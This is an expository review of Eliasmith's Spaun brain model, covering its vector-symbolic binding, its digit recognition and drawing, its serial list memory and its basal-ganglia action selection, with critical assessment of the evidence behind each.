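Each operation in a chain adds noise from the neurons to the noise from interference. Gosmann and Eliasmith (2016), in *Optimizing Semantic Pointer Representations for Symbol-Like Processing in Spiking Neural Networks*, found an avoidable source of this error. Modellers divide a long vector among many small groups of neurons and, by default, solved for decoders that cover values up to 1. The elements of a 64-dimensional vector of length 1 are typically only about 0.125 in size, so much of each group's accuracy went to values that hardly ever occur.

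They derived a formula for the expected error as a function of the range r that a group covers:

E(r) = E_inside × P(inside r) + E_outside × P(outside r)

If r is too small, the group cuts off the larger values, and if it is too large, the group represents all values less precisely. The best range is the one with the lowest total. They compared it with the default in simulations of spiking neurons:

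| Operation | Error reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Representing a vector | 2.3 to 4.6 |
| Circular convolution | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| Dot product | 6.6 to 25.7 |

The paper's summary gives an accuracy improvement of up to 25 times for common operations, but that figure applies only to the dot product. Binding improved least, although Gosmann and Eliasmith note that it uses a large share of the resources in models of this type. The method also increases the error for the rare vectors with an unusually large element.

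Even modest gains add up over a whole model. Gosmann and Eliasmith tested the method on a network that performs the n-back task, in which people decide whether the current item matches the one shown n steps earlier. Information passes through 11 optimised groups of neurons in this network. The model has 92,250 neurons, and they estimate that it would need at least 260,000 to do equally well without the optimisation. The first Spaun, published four years earlier, did not use this optimisation.

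### Whether this is real symbol processing

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn set out a demand that every neural network theory of thought has had to face since. They pointed out that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "Jo loves Sam" can also understand "Sam loves Jo". According to *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, a system that meets this demand has to use the same representations of Jo, Sam and loving in both sentences, the same representations of the two roles, and the same way of combining them.

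A classical symbol system, such as logic or a programming language, meets the demand easily because its expressions contain the symbols themselves. *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013) summarises Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that a neural network could behave systematically only by implementing such a system. The network would then matter to psychology about as much as a computer's wiring matters to someone who wants to understand a program.

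In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product as an answer. It binds two vectors by multiplying every element of one by every element of the other and keeping all the products. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that this was just another implementation of a classical system. Tensor products also grow very fast. Binding two 20-dimensional vectors gives 400 numbers, and binding three gives 8,000.

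Plate's holographic reduced representations, which the SPA adopts, add those products together in groups so that the result stays the same size as the original vectors. In the four-dimensional example above, the 16 products become four sums. The sums don't contain enough information to recover everything exactly.

Stewart and Eliasmith estimate what four schemes would require in a brain. They favour the fourth, and their estimates for the other three depend on their assumptions about vocabulary and group size.

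| Scheme | How it represents structure | Estimated requirement |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | A separate group of neurons for each possible statement | 32 billion groups for 4,000 nouns and 2,000 verbs |
| Neural blackboard | Reusable slots, each connected to every word of its type | About 800 million neurons for 50,000 words |
| Tensor products | All products of the elements | 1.2 billion neurons for a sentence with one clause inside another |
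| Holographic reduced representations | A vector of fixed size | 350,000 neurons for up to 100 terms |

Holographic reduced representations do meet the demand for systematicity as stated above. "The dog chases the boy" and "the boy chases the dog" use the same word vectors, role vectors and operations. A network can even transform a sentence without taking it apart. In *Biological cognition*, Eliasmith constructs the vector

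T = AGENT⁺ ⊛ THEME + CHASE⁺ ⊛ HUG + THEME⁺ ⊛ AGENT

Binding T to the sentence P gives a noisy version of "the boy hugs the dog". The same T works for any other pair of characters. Eliasmith also simulated a network of 10,000 neurons that answers four questions about different sentences with no change to its connections. One of the questions is "Who fell?" for the sentence "The dog chasing the boy caused the boy to fall". The network kept working with an average of 1,221 of the 4,000 neurons in its central group removed.

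These representations lack the defining feature of a classical system, because the vector for DOG is not present in AGENT ⊛ DOG. Critics can therefore object that the SPA only approximates symbols. Calmus, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Structured sequence processing and combinatorial binding*, use Plate's operations in their own brain model and concede that these operations are "not classically compositional", since the combined vector does not precisely reflect its parts. A practical consequence, according to Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II*, is that whether such a system behaves deterministically depends on design choices such as the number of dimensions and the number of vectors added together.

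Eliasmith considers this loss of information an advantage, because people also make more mistakes as sentences become longer and more deeply nested. A classical theory allows structures of any depth, so human limits must come from something outside it, such as a shortage of memory. In the SPA, the limits follow from the way vectors combine. Stewart and Eliasmith add that human performance declines gradually, whereas a neural blackboard with ten slots for nouns handles ten nouns perfectly and cannot represent an eleventh.

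The reply is only partly convincing. Stewart and Eliasmith show that tensor products, which they class as a classical system, also lose accuracy gradually when the neurons are noisy. Gradual decline therefore does not favour non-classical theories over classical ones. Loss of information also does not by itself predict where human limits lie. With 3,500 dimensions a structure can have 100 terms, far more than anyone can keep in mind, so the theory can match human errors only with the right number of dimensions and the right amount of noise.

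The modeller also decides how to turn a sentence into roles and fillers. Eliasmith calls his treatment of this "self-consciously superficial". Spaun's tasks hardly test the theory on this point, because they require little more than lists of digits with their positions, and no deeply nested structures.

### Vector symbolic architectures since Spaun

Holographic reduced representations belong to a family that Ross Gayler named vector symbolic architectures. Its members differ mainly in how they bind vectors. Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes, for example, bind vectors of zeros and ones with the exclusive-or function. Eliasmith says the SPA does not depend on which member a modeller chooses.

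The family has continued to grow. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) presents a version of the programming language Lisp that works entirely with such vectors. Lisp programs consist of lists inside lists, so they demand much more structure than anything in Spaun. The paper presents the family as an answer to an old tension between the brain's machinery and the properties that cognition seems to require.

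Other recent work compares these architectures with the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer's attention mechanism compares a query vector with a set of key vectors and returns a blend of the value vectors whose keys match best. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets the queries and keys as roles, the values as fillers, and the weighting as a soft form of unbinding. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) calls attention "a quintessential example" of how useful the approach is.

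Spaun and transformers share the general idea of matching roles to fillers by similarity, but they store information differently. A transformer keeps a separate key and value for each piece of text, so its memory grows with the text. Spaun adds everything into one vector of fixed size, so the items interfere with one another. The success of transformers therefore isn't evidence that the brain compresses structures the way Spaun does.

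## How Spaun sees digits and draws its answers

Spaun's visual hierarchy turns images into vectors, and its motor hierarchy turns vectors into arm movements. Image recognition (A1) and copy drawing (A0) use little beyond these two hierarchies and brief storage in memory.

### From pixels to fifty numbers

A 28-by-28-pixel image is a vector of 784 brightness values. It passes through four layers of units, each corresponding to a stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects.

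| Stage | Size of the vector | Brain area | Spiking neurons in the 2012 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 784 | none | no |
| First layer | 1,000 | V1 | no |
| Second layer | 500 | V2 | no |
| Third layer | 300 | V4 | no |
| Top layer | 50 | Inferior temporal cortex | yes |

A unit is one number in a vector, not one neuron. The first layer has more units than the image has pixels, so compression starts only at the second layer. The 50 numbers in the top layer are the visual semantic pointer.

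Eliasmith's group trained these layers as auto-encoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it from the compressed version. The building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine. It has a visible layer, which holds the data, and a hidden layer, which comes to detect patterns in the data. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units within a layer do not connect to each other. In the simplest version each unit is either on or off, and hidden unit j switches on with probability

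p(hⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cⱼ − Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ))

where vᵢ is the state of visible unit i, wᵢⱼ the weight between the two units and cⱼ a constant that makes the hidden unit more or less ready to switch on. The same weights also work in the other direction, from the hidden units back to a reconstructed image. Training compares the real image with the reconstruction:

Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for real images − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for reconstructions)

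The angle brackets stand for an average over many images, and ε sets the speed of learning. Suppose a pixel and a hidden unit are on together for 80% of the real images but only 50% of the reconstructions. With ε at 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.03, and the two become more likely to switch on together. This step doesn't require labeled images. Once one machine reconstructs its input well, its hidden layer supplies the data for the next machine, and so on up to the layer of 50.

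The first layer learned from photographs of natural scenes instead of digits. According to *Biological cognition*, the laboratory did this for biological relevance, because the resulting units respond to edges at particular positions and angles, much as cells in V1 do. The remaining layers learned from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and at this stage the laboratory did tell the network which digit each image showed.

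If the modeller fixes the vector of 50 numbers at the top and runs the network backwards, the lower layers generate an image that would have produced that vector. A slanted 8 that is encoded and then regenerated this way keeps its slant. Averaging the vectors of all the 2s and running the network backwards from the result gives a typical 2, although it is a blend of 2s with a looped base and 2s with a straight one.

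Only the top layer uses spiking neurons. The computer calculates the other three with ordinary arithmetic and adds the time course of neural signals. Eliasmith and his co-authors estimate that spiking versions would have needed about 250,000 more neurons, or roughly 140 for each of the 1,800 units, and that the available computers could not have run the larger model. Three of the brain areas in Spaun's anatomical diagram are therefore not simulated with spiking neurons, though in principle they could be. Stewart and colleagues wrote in their earlier conference paper that "all internal processing is performed using spiking neurons", but this is not true of the model in *Science*.

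*Biological cognition* leaves open whether spiking networks could learn such a hierarchy with biologically plausible rules. It also notes that most models of this type lack the connections that skip levels in real cortex.

### From a picture to a number

When two people each write a 4, their digits produce similar but not identical vectors at the top of the hierarchy, so the information encoding subsystem has to replace both vectors with the single vector FOUR.

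In the forum thread *Numeric Vector Classification using SPA*, Spaun 2.0's developer explains how this successor to Spaun identifies digits. The network sends its 50-number vector to an associative memory, which resembles the clean-up memory described earlier, except that its output is a different vector from the input, in a different space. Some of the memory's neurons respond to visual vectors typical of a 4, and their output connections produce FOUR.

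According to the same thread, the developer had trained the visual network on digits alone, so its final output could only be one of ten classes, none of which fits an A or a question mark. Unexpectedly, the layer just below that output responded to the letters and symbols distinctively enough for the associative memory to tell them apart without further training. The features that separate handwritten digits evidently also separate a handful of other characters, though this is far from a general ability to read.

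### How accurately it reads

Spaun recognises 94% of handwritten digits that were not in its training set. Eliasmith and his co-authors give human accuracy as about 98%, and Stewart and colleagues conclude that Spaun "compares well to humans on this task".

The human figure comes from a different task. In *Human Performance on the USPS Database*, Chaaban and Scheessele (2007) found that people misread 2.37% of single digits from the US Postal Service's collection, and they note that two earlier studies found somewhat different rates. Spaun reads MNIST digits, which come from other writers. If the two collections were equally hard, Spaun would make about two and a half times as many errors as people, but nobody in this comparison tested people on Spaun's images. *Biological cognition* uses the same study to argue that networks of this type outperform humans, because the laboratory's non-spiking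 version misread less than 2% of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. That difference is less than half a percentage point, too small to mean much when the digits come from two collections.

The difference between that non-spiking network and Spaun, which has an error rate of 6%, is more informative. The group did not trace Spaun's extra errors to their causes, but neural fluctuations and imperfect decoders cause errors elsewhere in Spaun, and a conventional network has neither.

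Spaun was behind its time at recognising digits. An error rate under 2% was normal for machine vision when Eliasmith drafted the chapter around 2010. Yann LeCun's convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, had fallen below 1% on MNIST in the late 1990s, and by 2012 the best systems were close to 0.2%. In autumn 2012 a convolutional network won the ImageNet contest, which involves photographs in a thousand categories. Researchers soon stopped training vision systems one Boltzmann machine at a time and trained whole networks on labelled images instead, and MNIST is now an exercise for beginners.

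If Spaun read digits with the same 94% accuracy in its other tasks, it would read all five digits of a list correctly only about 73% of the time. But the group used randomly chosen, unfamiliar handwriting only in recognition and copy drawing, so the memory and reasoning scores are weak evidence of how well Spaun would handle such handwriting in those tasks.

### From a number to a pen stroke

Spaun's motor system has a ready-made command for each digit, which unpacks into a series of points for the pen to pass through. The motor processing subsystem holds back the next digit until the arm has finished the current one. The rest of the motor hierarchy moves the arm from each point to the next.

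The design comes from DeWolf and Eliasmith (2011), in *The neural optimal control hierarchy for motor control*. Many conventional controllers plan a path first and then force the limb to follow it. Theirs uses optimal feedback control, which plans and moves at the same time, choosing the best action from wherever the arm happens to be. "Best" means the lowest total cost, as defined by the Bellman equation:

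v(x) = min over u of [ℓ(x, u) + expected v(x′)]

Here x is the present state of the arm, u is a possible action, ℓ is its immediate cost, and x′ is the state that follows. The function v gives the cost of the whole remaining movement. Suppose one action costs 1 and leads to a state from which the rest of the movement costs 5, while another costs 3 and leads to a state from which the rest costs 2. The second action is better because its total cost is 5 rather than 6, even though its immediate cost is higher.

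Such a controller corrects only the errors that interfere with the goal, so it can reach the same target by a slightly different route each time, as people do.

The problem is hard because the number of possible future states grows exponentially with the distance to the goal. DeWolf and Eliasmith therefore use a version in which the controller shifts the probabilities of the next states instead of picking a discrete action. Substituting z(x) = exp(−v(x)) makes the Bellman equation linear in z, so standard methods can solve it. Because the equation is linear, the controller can also build the solution for a new target as a weighted sum of existing solutions, provided that the arm and the costs stay the same.

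In Spaun, the controller works out its command in terms of the hand's position in space and then converts it for the joints. The conversion depends on the arm's posture. Take an arm with two segments of length 1, the upper arm pointing right and the forearm pointing straight up. To push the hand upwards with a force of 1, the shoulder must supply a torque of 1 and the elbow none, because the line of the force runs through the elbow. To push the hand to the right with the same force, both joints must supply a torque of 1 clockwise. The general rule is

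torques = Jᵀ × force

where J, the Jacobian matrix, describes how far the hand moves for a small turn of each joint. Its entries change as the arm moves, so the network cannot use a fixed conversion.

DeWolf and Eliasmith tested their framework by damaging it. Disturbing the model's basal ganglia caused errors in the arm's movements like those seen in Huntington's disease, and disturbing its cerebellum reproduced problems seen in patients with cerebellar lesions. The supplement to the *Science* paper cites these results in support of Spaun's motor hierarchy, but they come from the earlier model. Spaun has no cerebellum, and its basal ganglia select the next step of a task.

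### Why copy a digit as well as recognise it

In the copy drawing task, the arm has to reproduce the loop or slant of the particular 2 that Spaun saw. The image is gone by the time the question mark appears, so Spaun has to remember those details. The recognition task doesn't require this, because a system could pass it by keeping only a label for which of the ten digits it saw.

For this task Spaun skips the conversion to a concept and keeps the visual vector. Stewart and colleagues gave the model five visually distinct examples of each digit, each with a pen movement that draws it. They calculated connection weights for a linear function from the visual vector to the pen movement. The function extends the pattern in the examples to new images. If a digit leaning 10 degrees goes with a pen path leaning 10, and a digit leaning 20 with a path leaning 20, then a digit leaning 15 gets a path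 in between. In the basal ganglia, the task needs only one more rule than recognition does: if the question mark appears during task 0, route the memory to the arm through this function.

Spaun's copies preserve some fine features of the originals, such as whether a 2 has a loop and where the loop of a 6 closes, and they generally follow the original's slant. Stewart and colleagues concede that the result "is not a perfect reconstruction". The evidence consists of pictures, including 20 pairs of originals and copies in the *Science* paper, with no measure of how alike they are.

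The examples show that the 50 numbers serve two purposes. The vectors for all 2s are alike enough for Spaun to classify them together, but they still differ enough to guide the hand in drawing each one. This is Spaun's best demonstration of what "semantic" means in "semantic pointer".

It is weaker evidence about drawing. There are only 50 example pairs, and a linear function of 50 numbers can normally fit that many exactly, so only unfamiliar handwriting tests the function. Even then, it can only blend and extend pen movements that the modellers supplied, so Spaun could not copy a triangle. Running the visual hierarchy backwards would recover a picture of the input but not the order of the strokes, and Spaun does not draw this way.

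### The limits of one fixed eye

Spaun doesn't have to search for anything, because each character appears alone in the frame and the model's eye and attention are both fixed. People, by contrast, put much of their visual effort into deciding where to look. Spaun's percepts and concepts are also largely limited to the digits 0 to 9, which Eliasmith and his co-authors attribute to the need to keep the model manageable. In the supplement, they say that their training methods extend to more complex images and that they have a separate model of attention that could fit into Spaun.

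Choo's *Spaun 2.0* describes a successor that handles colour images of 256 by 256 pixels and whose arm adapts to unknown forces.

### Spiking motor control since Spaun

Members of the same laboratory have since moved from a simple simulated arm to a simulated humanoid robot. In *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control*, Steffen, DeWolf and colleagues (2026) use spiking neurons to make a Unitree H1 walk, stop, draw a digit in the air and walk on. They believe theirs is the first spiking controller to combine walking with arm control on a full-sized humanoid.

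The arm has four joints and moves in three dimensions. Its controller combines the Jacobian with the arm's inertia:

torques = Jᵀ Mₓ kₚ x̃

where x̃ is the distance still to go in each direction, kₚ sets how hard the arm pulls towards the target and Mₓ accounts for inertia. Additional groups of neurons, modelled on the cerebellum, damp the movement and compensate for gravity.

The difficulty, as always with the Neural Engineering Framework, was the number of values that a single group of neurons must represent, here four joint angles and three distances. Because the formula is linear in x̃, Steffen and colleagues could give each direction its own group, which represents only five values, and add up the results. If each extra value required ten times as many neurons, one group for seven values would need ten million neurons, while three groups for five values each would need 300,000 in total.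 They used 8,000 neurons per group and 25,550 for the whole arm controller. In a 15-second test, the hand came within 4 centimetres of 16 successive targets.

For walking, they converted a conventional network into spiking neurons, as in Spaun's visual system. The network could already walk, and they replaced each of its hidden units with 20 neurons, though 10 worked about as well. Small errors matter more in walking than in digit recognition because they carry over, with an error in one step changing the robot's posture and so the input for the next. The spiking version stayed close to the original's path but swayed slightly from side to side.

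The robot walks only on flat ground, and the simulation fixes its pelvis in place while it draws because the controller cannot yet keep the robot balanced. The robot follows a pen path that the experimenters provide, whereas Spaun determines what to draw from an image.

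## How Spaun remembers lists and answers questions about them

Spaun stores a list the same way for serial working memory (A3) and question answering (A5), as a single vector in working memory.

### Holding a vector after the image has gone

Spaun keeps a digit's vector in groups of neurons with feedback connections, and the memory fades because the feedback is slightly too weak to sustain it. With a time constant of 5 seconds, for example, the memory would have 94% of its strength after 0.3 seconds, the time from one digit to the next, 37% after 5 seconds, and 5% after 15 seconds.

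A simple feedback circuit is hard to load because it adds up its input over time. An input of 1 leaves a stored value of 1 if it lasts a second, but only 0.5 if it lasts half a second. *The Ordinal Serial Encoding Model* (Choo, 2010), a thesis that laid the groundwork for Spaun's list memory, solves this with a second group of neurons that passes on the difference between the input and the stored value. The stored value changes until it matches the input. Inhibitory connections then silence the second group, so the stored value remains when the input disappears. The inhibition has to reach every neuron directly, because a strong negative vector would make the neurons with opposite encoders fire.

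To extend a list, the circuit has to read out the old contents while it writes the new ones. If a store received its own output plus the new digit, it would keep adding the digit until its neurons reached their limits. Choo therefore uses two stores. One holds the old list and supplies it to the other, which also receives the new digit, and the two swap roles when the next digit arrives. He cautions that the brain may do this differently. Memory of this kind needs many neurons, and Eliasmith and his co-authors estimate that one more working memory network would add about 200,000 to Spaun.

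### Storing and recalling 4, 7, 2

Spaun binds each digit to a vector for its position. It generates the positions from one random unitary vector, here called POS, by binding it to itself repeatedly:

P1 = POS

P2 = P1 ⊛ POS

P3 = P2 ⊛ POS

When the 4 appears, Spaun stores P1 ⊛ FOUR. It adds P2 ⊛ SEVEN after the second digit and P3 ⊛ TWO after the third.

Psychologists had modelled list memory with bound vectors since the 1970s. *A Spiking Neuron Model of Serial-Order Recall*, by Choo and Eliasmith, took a first step towards running such a memory in spiking neurons. Some of the older models linked each item to the one before it instead of to a position. A 1996 experiment that Choo discusses counts against such chains. Richard Henson and colleagues gave people lists that alternated between letters that rhyme, such as B, D and G, and letters that do not, such as H, K and M. In a chain, confusing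 B with D should also disrupt recall of the next letter. But people recalled the non-rhyming letters at least as well as in lists without rhymes, so their accuracy rose and fell from one letter to the next. Choo's model, which binds items to positions, reproduces this sawtooth pattern when he gives the rhyming letters similar vectors.

Spaun generates its positions by repeated binding. When Choo tried this method two years earlier, it weakened recall of the first items and almost removed the advantage of the last ones. Choo had to rescale his vectors, and the method may work in Spaun because its vectors are unitary and keep their length.

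Each digit goes into two stores. In one, the old list fades as new digits arrive, and in the other it grows:

fading store: Mᵢ = γ Mᵢ₋₁ + Pᵢ ⊛ Itemᵢ, with γ below 1

growing store: Nᵢ = ρ Nᵢ₋₁ + Pᵢ ⊛ Itemᵢ, with ρ above 1

The growing store stands in for rehearsal, since people silently repeat the early items of a list more often than the late ones. The full memory is the sum of the two. With γ at 0.4 and ρ at 1.3, which exaggerates the fading, the strengths after the third digit are:

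| Digit | Fading store | Growing store | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.85 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

When the question mark appears, the basal ganglia connect the memory to the circuits for recall. The network convolves the sum with P1⁺, which gives 1.85 × FOUR plus noise from the other two terms. A clean-up memory turns this into FOUR, the motor system looks up the command for a 4, and the arm draws it. The network then repeats the process with P2⁺ to get SEVEN and with P3⁺ to get TWO.

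Choo's clean-up memory ignores any result that scores below 0.3 and counts the item as omitted. A similar cut-off in Spaun would help explain the dashes it draws. In a list of six, the right digit's ideal score is 0.41, so a drop of about a quarter would put it below the cut-off.

### Why the ends of a list are easiest

People recall the first items of a list best, which psychologists call the primacy effect. The last items also have an advantage over the middle ones, the recency effect. In the model, item k of a list of n items has a strength of

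γⁿ⁻ᵏ + ρⁿ⁻ᵏ

The first term is larger for late items and the second is larger for early ones, so the weakest item falls between the two ends of the list. With the values in the table, the strengths in a list of seven items would be 4.8, 3.7, 2.9, 2.3, 1.9, 1.7 and 2.0.

The two stores also explain why people lose their advantage in recalling the last items when they have to wait before answering. During the delay the fading store empties, leaving only the growing store, in which early items are strongest. In experimental data from 1968 that Choo uses, this recency effect shrinks as the delay increases and is gone after 18 seconds.

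With a more realistic rate of fading, though, the equations do not produce a recency effect. The last item is stronger than the one before it only if γ + ρ is less than 2. A time constant of 5 seconds makes γ equal to 0.94 at Spaun's pace, so ρ would have to be below 1.06. Choo sets ρ to 1.6. With that value, the first item of a seven-item list would be about 17 times as strong in the growing store as the last.

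*Biological cognition* reports that a direct simulation of the equations does not match human recall, and neither does a version that keeps the memory vector at a constant length. The model matches human recall only when it runs on neurons. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, so a group of them cannot represent an ever longer vector, and this limits how far the early items can grow. Unlike exact rescaling, this limit takes effect gradually. Eliasmith considers this the most interesting feature of the model because a property of single cells shapes a well-known result in psychology. It also makes the explanation less simple than the two equations suggest, because the recall curve depends on how soon the neurons saturate, which modellers influence when they choose the range of values that each group covers.

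### How well the model matches people

Eliasmith and his co-authors ran Spaun 40 times for each list length from four to seven digits. Each run used newly drawn random neurons to represent a different person. They compared the results with a 1999 experiment by Barbara Dosher, in which people saw digits in quick succession. Average human accuracy lies within the model's 95% confidence interval for 17 of the 22 positions across the four list lengths. The model also shows primacy and recency effects.

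This is a fairly good match, but the test is lenient. If each run is one list, an accuracy of 80% over 40 runs has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the model could be off by that much and still pass. Spaun still misses five averages, while a perfect model would miss about one if the human figures were exact. Dosher reported only averages, so the comparison does not test whether Spaun's runs vary as much as people do.

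The case for the memory design also depends on earlier work. The supplement to the *Science* paper says this approach had reproduced seven working memory experiments with an "independent fit of only two parameters". *Biological cognition* says the laboratory set both parameters from separate experiments. It based the rate of fading on a 1974 study by Judith Reitman, in which people listened for a tone for 15 seconds to prevent them from rehearsing a list. They then recalled 65% of the items they could recall immediately after the list. Choo switched off the growing store, gave the model five items and adjusted the feedback until it also lost 35% over 15 seconds. The best value was 0.9775, meaning the feedback returned 97.75% of the stored vector.

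For the growing store, *Biological cognition* cites a 1971 study by Dewey Rundus that counted how often people rehearsed each item. The thesis gives a different account. Choo shows that a value of 1.2 gives a curve shaped like Rundus's counts, but he ran his simulations with 1.6 because it "produced the best match" to the experiments he was modelling. At least in the thesis, then, only the fading was set independently of the test data. The results are therefore not pure predictions, though two numbers are still very few for so many recall curves.

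The thesis also reports where the model fails:

- It swaps the first two items with others more often than people do.
- After a delay, it remembers the start of long lists too well.
- When people recall a list backwards, they do worse on the early items, but the model does not.

Choo attributes the first and third failures to the growing store, which never loses anything, and the second to his simple way of simulating rehearsal. When he switched off the growing store for backward recall, the model's performance on the second half of the list was closer to people's.

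### Asking "what" and "where"

To find which digit is in position 2 of the list 4, 7, 2, or where the 7 is, Spaun unbinds the same memory with different vectors:

memory ⊛ P2⁺ ≈ SEVEN

memory ⊛ SEVEN⁺ ≈ P2

This works because circular convolution gives the same result in either order. The vector P2 ⊛ SEVEN doesn't encode which part was the position and which was the digit, so Spaun can use either one to recover the other.

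Spaun draws its answers to both types of question from the same term in its memory, with the same strength. The position and number vectors are all unitary, so neither unbinding distorts its answer more than the other. Eliasmith and his co-authors therefore predict that people will be equally accurate on both types, with primacy and recency effects in each. In their simulation, ten instances of Spaun each answered both types of question about every position in a list of seven. With only ten answers for each position and question type, the simulation could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the algebra is a better reason to expect equal accuracy.

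The prediction applies most clearly to lists without repeated digits. If 7 appears in positions 2 and 5, asking for the position of 7 returns a blend of P2 and P5, but the question of which digit is in position 2 still has one answer.

In 2012 the group listed the prediction as untested because there were no human data for this specific task. The experiment would be simple to run. If people were clearly worse at "where" questions, for example, they might be searching the list from the start until they reach the digit, which Spaun does not do.

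### One shared memory or separate slots

Spaun uses the same neurons to hold the whole list, so each new digit changes their activity. Other models of working memory assume a fixed number of separate slots that each hold one item, so adding a 7 to a list leaves the neurons that already hold a 4 unchanged.

Eliasmith and his co-authors turn this difference into a prediction about the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that Spaun's working memory partly represents. A researcher would record the neurons there while an animal or person remembers one item, then while they remember lists of up to five items that include it, and measure how similar the patterns of activity are. If all items are equally strong, the similarity in a shared memory falls from 1 for a single item to 0.45 for five, while in the neurons of a single slot it stays at 1.

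The group calculated the expected similarities from ideal vectors, not from Spaun's spikes, although the model could supply them. The supplement lists this prediction as untested too. A real experiment would be harder to interpret because electrodes may record neurons from several slots. The combined pattern would then change with every new item even if each slot kept its contents unchanged.

Spaun does have some slots. It has several memory networks, some of which hold a single uncompressed vector, and Choo compares the paired stores in his circuit to dedicated memory slots with gates. The shared memory is how Spaun fits several items into one such network.

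### Later memory models

In the original design, both stores hold their contents in ongoing neural activity. This is plausible for memories that last a few seconds, but neuroscientists generally attribute longer-lasting ones to changes in connection weights, especially in the hippocampus. *CUE* (Gosmann and Eliasmith, 2020) keeps the fading store and replaces the growing one with weights that the network learns as it sees the list.

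These weights link each item to a context vector, which drifts as the list goes on:

cᵢ = √(1 − β²) cᵢ₋₁ + β × (context retrieved by item i)

The number β sets how fast the context drifts. If β is 0.6, each context keeps 0.8 of the previous one, so contexts are similar for neighbouring items but not for distant ones. When the network recalls an item, it also retrieves that item's context, which tends to bring back the neighbours. An item contributes only to the contexts that follow it, so recall is biased towards the next item.

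This matters most in free recall, where people may name the items in any order but tend to recall neighbouring items together and move forwards through the list. Gosmann and Eliasmith simulated 100 people who each saw 12 items. The model reproduces both tendencies and a strong recency effect in immediate recall. As in people, this effect mostly disappears after a 16-second distraction, but partly returns if there is also a distraction between each pair of items. In serial recall of ten items, nine of the model's ten confidence intervals overlap with those of the human data.

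Like people, the model also gets better at recalling a list that is repeated, although this required an extra set of learned associations and slowly decaying weights. Spaun's weights do not change during the list task, so it cannot benefit from repetition. The new learning rule can store an association after one exposure without erasing older ones. Gosmann and Eliasmith leave open how to make the rule depend only on information available at each synapse.

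Chouinard and Eliasmith (2026) extend the approach beyond lists in *A neural model of short-term and intermediate-term memory using neuro-symbolic representations*. Their model adds an intermediate-term memory that stores associations through rapid, temporary changes in synapses. They test it on three semantic and spatial tasks with few changes to its settings. Its accuracy differs from people's by an average of 0.12 in Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions, which is about six percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

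In *A Biologically Plausible, Dynamics-based Model of Memory Using Neurosymbolic Methods*, Chouinard (2026) criticises earlier models for treating memory as changing only when a new item arrives. Choo's equations work this way, but the fading store in his spiking network loses strength continuously. In Chouinard's model, forgetting comes from decay over time and the saturation of neurons. The model also links all the parts of a memory so that any one of them can retrieve the rest, much as Spaun can use a digit to find its position or a position to find its digit.

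In Chouinard's tests of serial, free and positional recall, 72.5% of the model's data points do not differ statistically significantly from human results. The other 27.5% do, whereas chance would produce only about 5% if the model were exactly right, but most of the differences are small. The model still uses a separate component that favours early items, so the modeller still has to build in the primacy effect.

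## How Spaun chooses what to do next and learns from reward

In the list task, Spaun first stores digits and then reads them out. The circuits for both jobs are present the whole time, and what changes is which of them pass on their vectors, and to where. According to Nengo's introduction to the architecture, Spaun's model of the basal ganglia handles all such control. It works in a loop that repeats many times a second:

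1. The cortex represents the current state, which includes what the eye sees, which task is under way and what the memories hold.
2. The striatum, the input stage of the basal ganglia, scores every available action by how well it suits that state.
3. The rest of the basal ganglia stops inhibiting the action with the highest score.
4. The thalamus, which relays signals back to the cortex, puts the action into effect by sending a vector to an area or opening a route between two areas.

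The action changes the state, so another action may have the highest score on the next pass. Most of these actions are internal steps, such as copying a vector into a memory, rather than movements.

### Scoring the actions and releasing the winner

Each action has a vector that describes the state it suits. Its score, or utility, is the dot product of that vector with the current state:

uₖ = mₖ · w

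Here w is the state and mₖ is the vector for action k. The connection weights from the cortex to the striatum contain all the mₖ, so the network scores every action at once. *Biological cognition* gives the example of stepping through the alphabet, which takes 25 actions of the form "if working memory contains A, set it to B". Once the modeller puts A into working memory, the loop runs through to Z without further input.

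To find the highest score, the group adapted a circuit that Kevin Gurney, Tony Prescott and Peter Redgrave published in 2001. The output of the basal ganglia is inhibitory, so an action wins when its own output falls to zero. Two signals meet at the output stage. The striatum inhibits each action's output in proportion to that action's utility. The subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that also receives input from the cortex, excites all the outputs equally, by half the sum of the utilities. With utilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is 1.6 and the excitation 0.8:

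| Action | Excitation | Inhibition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Only B is free to take effect. This arrangement needs no neuron that excites some targets and inhibits others, which real neurons seldom do.

The simple version fails when every utility is high. With utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the excitation is 1.2 and the lowest output is 0.3, so the model selects no action. Gurney and his colleagues therefore added the external globus pallidus, which reduces the excitation when the total is too large.

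Their model used one non-spiking unit for each action in each of five areas, or 15 units for three actions, and losing any one would break it. Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, in *Dynamic Behaviour of a Spiking Model of Action Selection*, replaced each unit with 20 spiking neurons, which made the circuit more robust and its timing realistic. In rats, the output neurons fall silent 14 to 17 milliseconds after a sudden input from the cortex. The model takes about 14 milliseconds when one action is clearly best, and it makes the new prediction that the delay rises to about 38 milliseconds when two are nearly equal.

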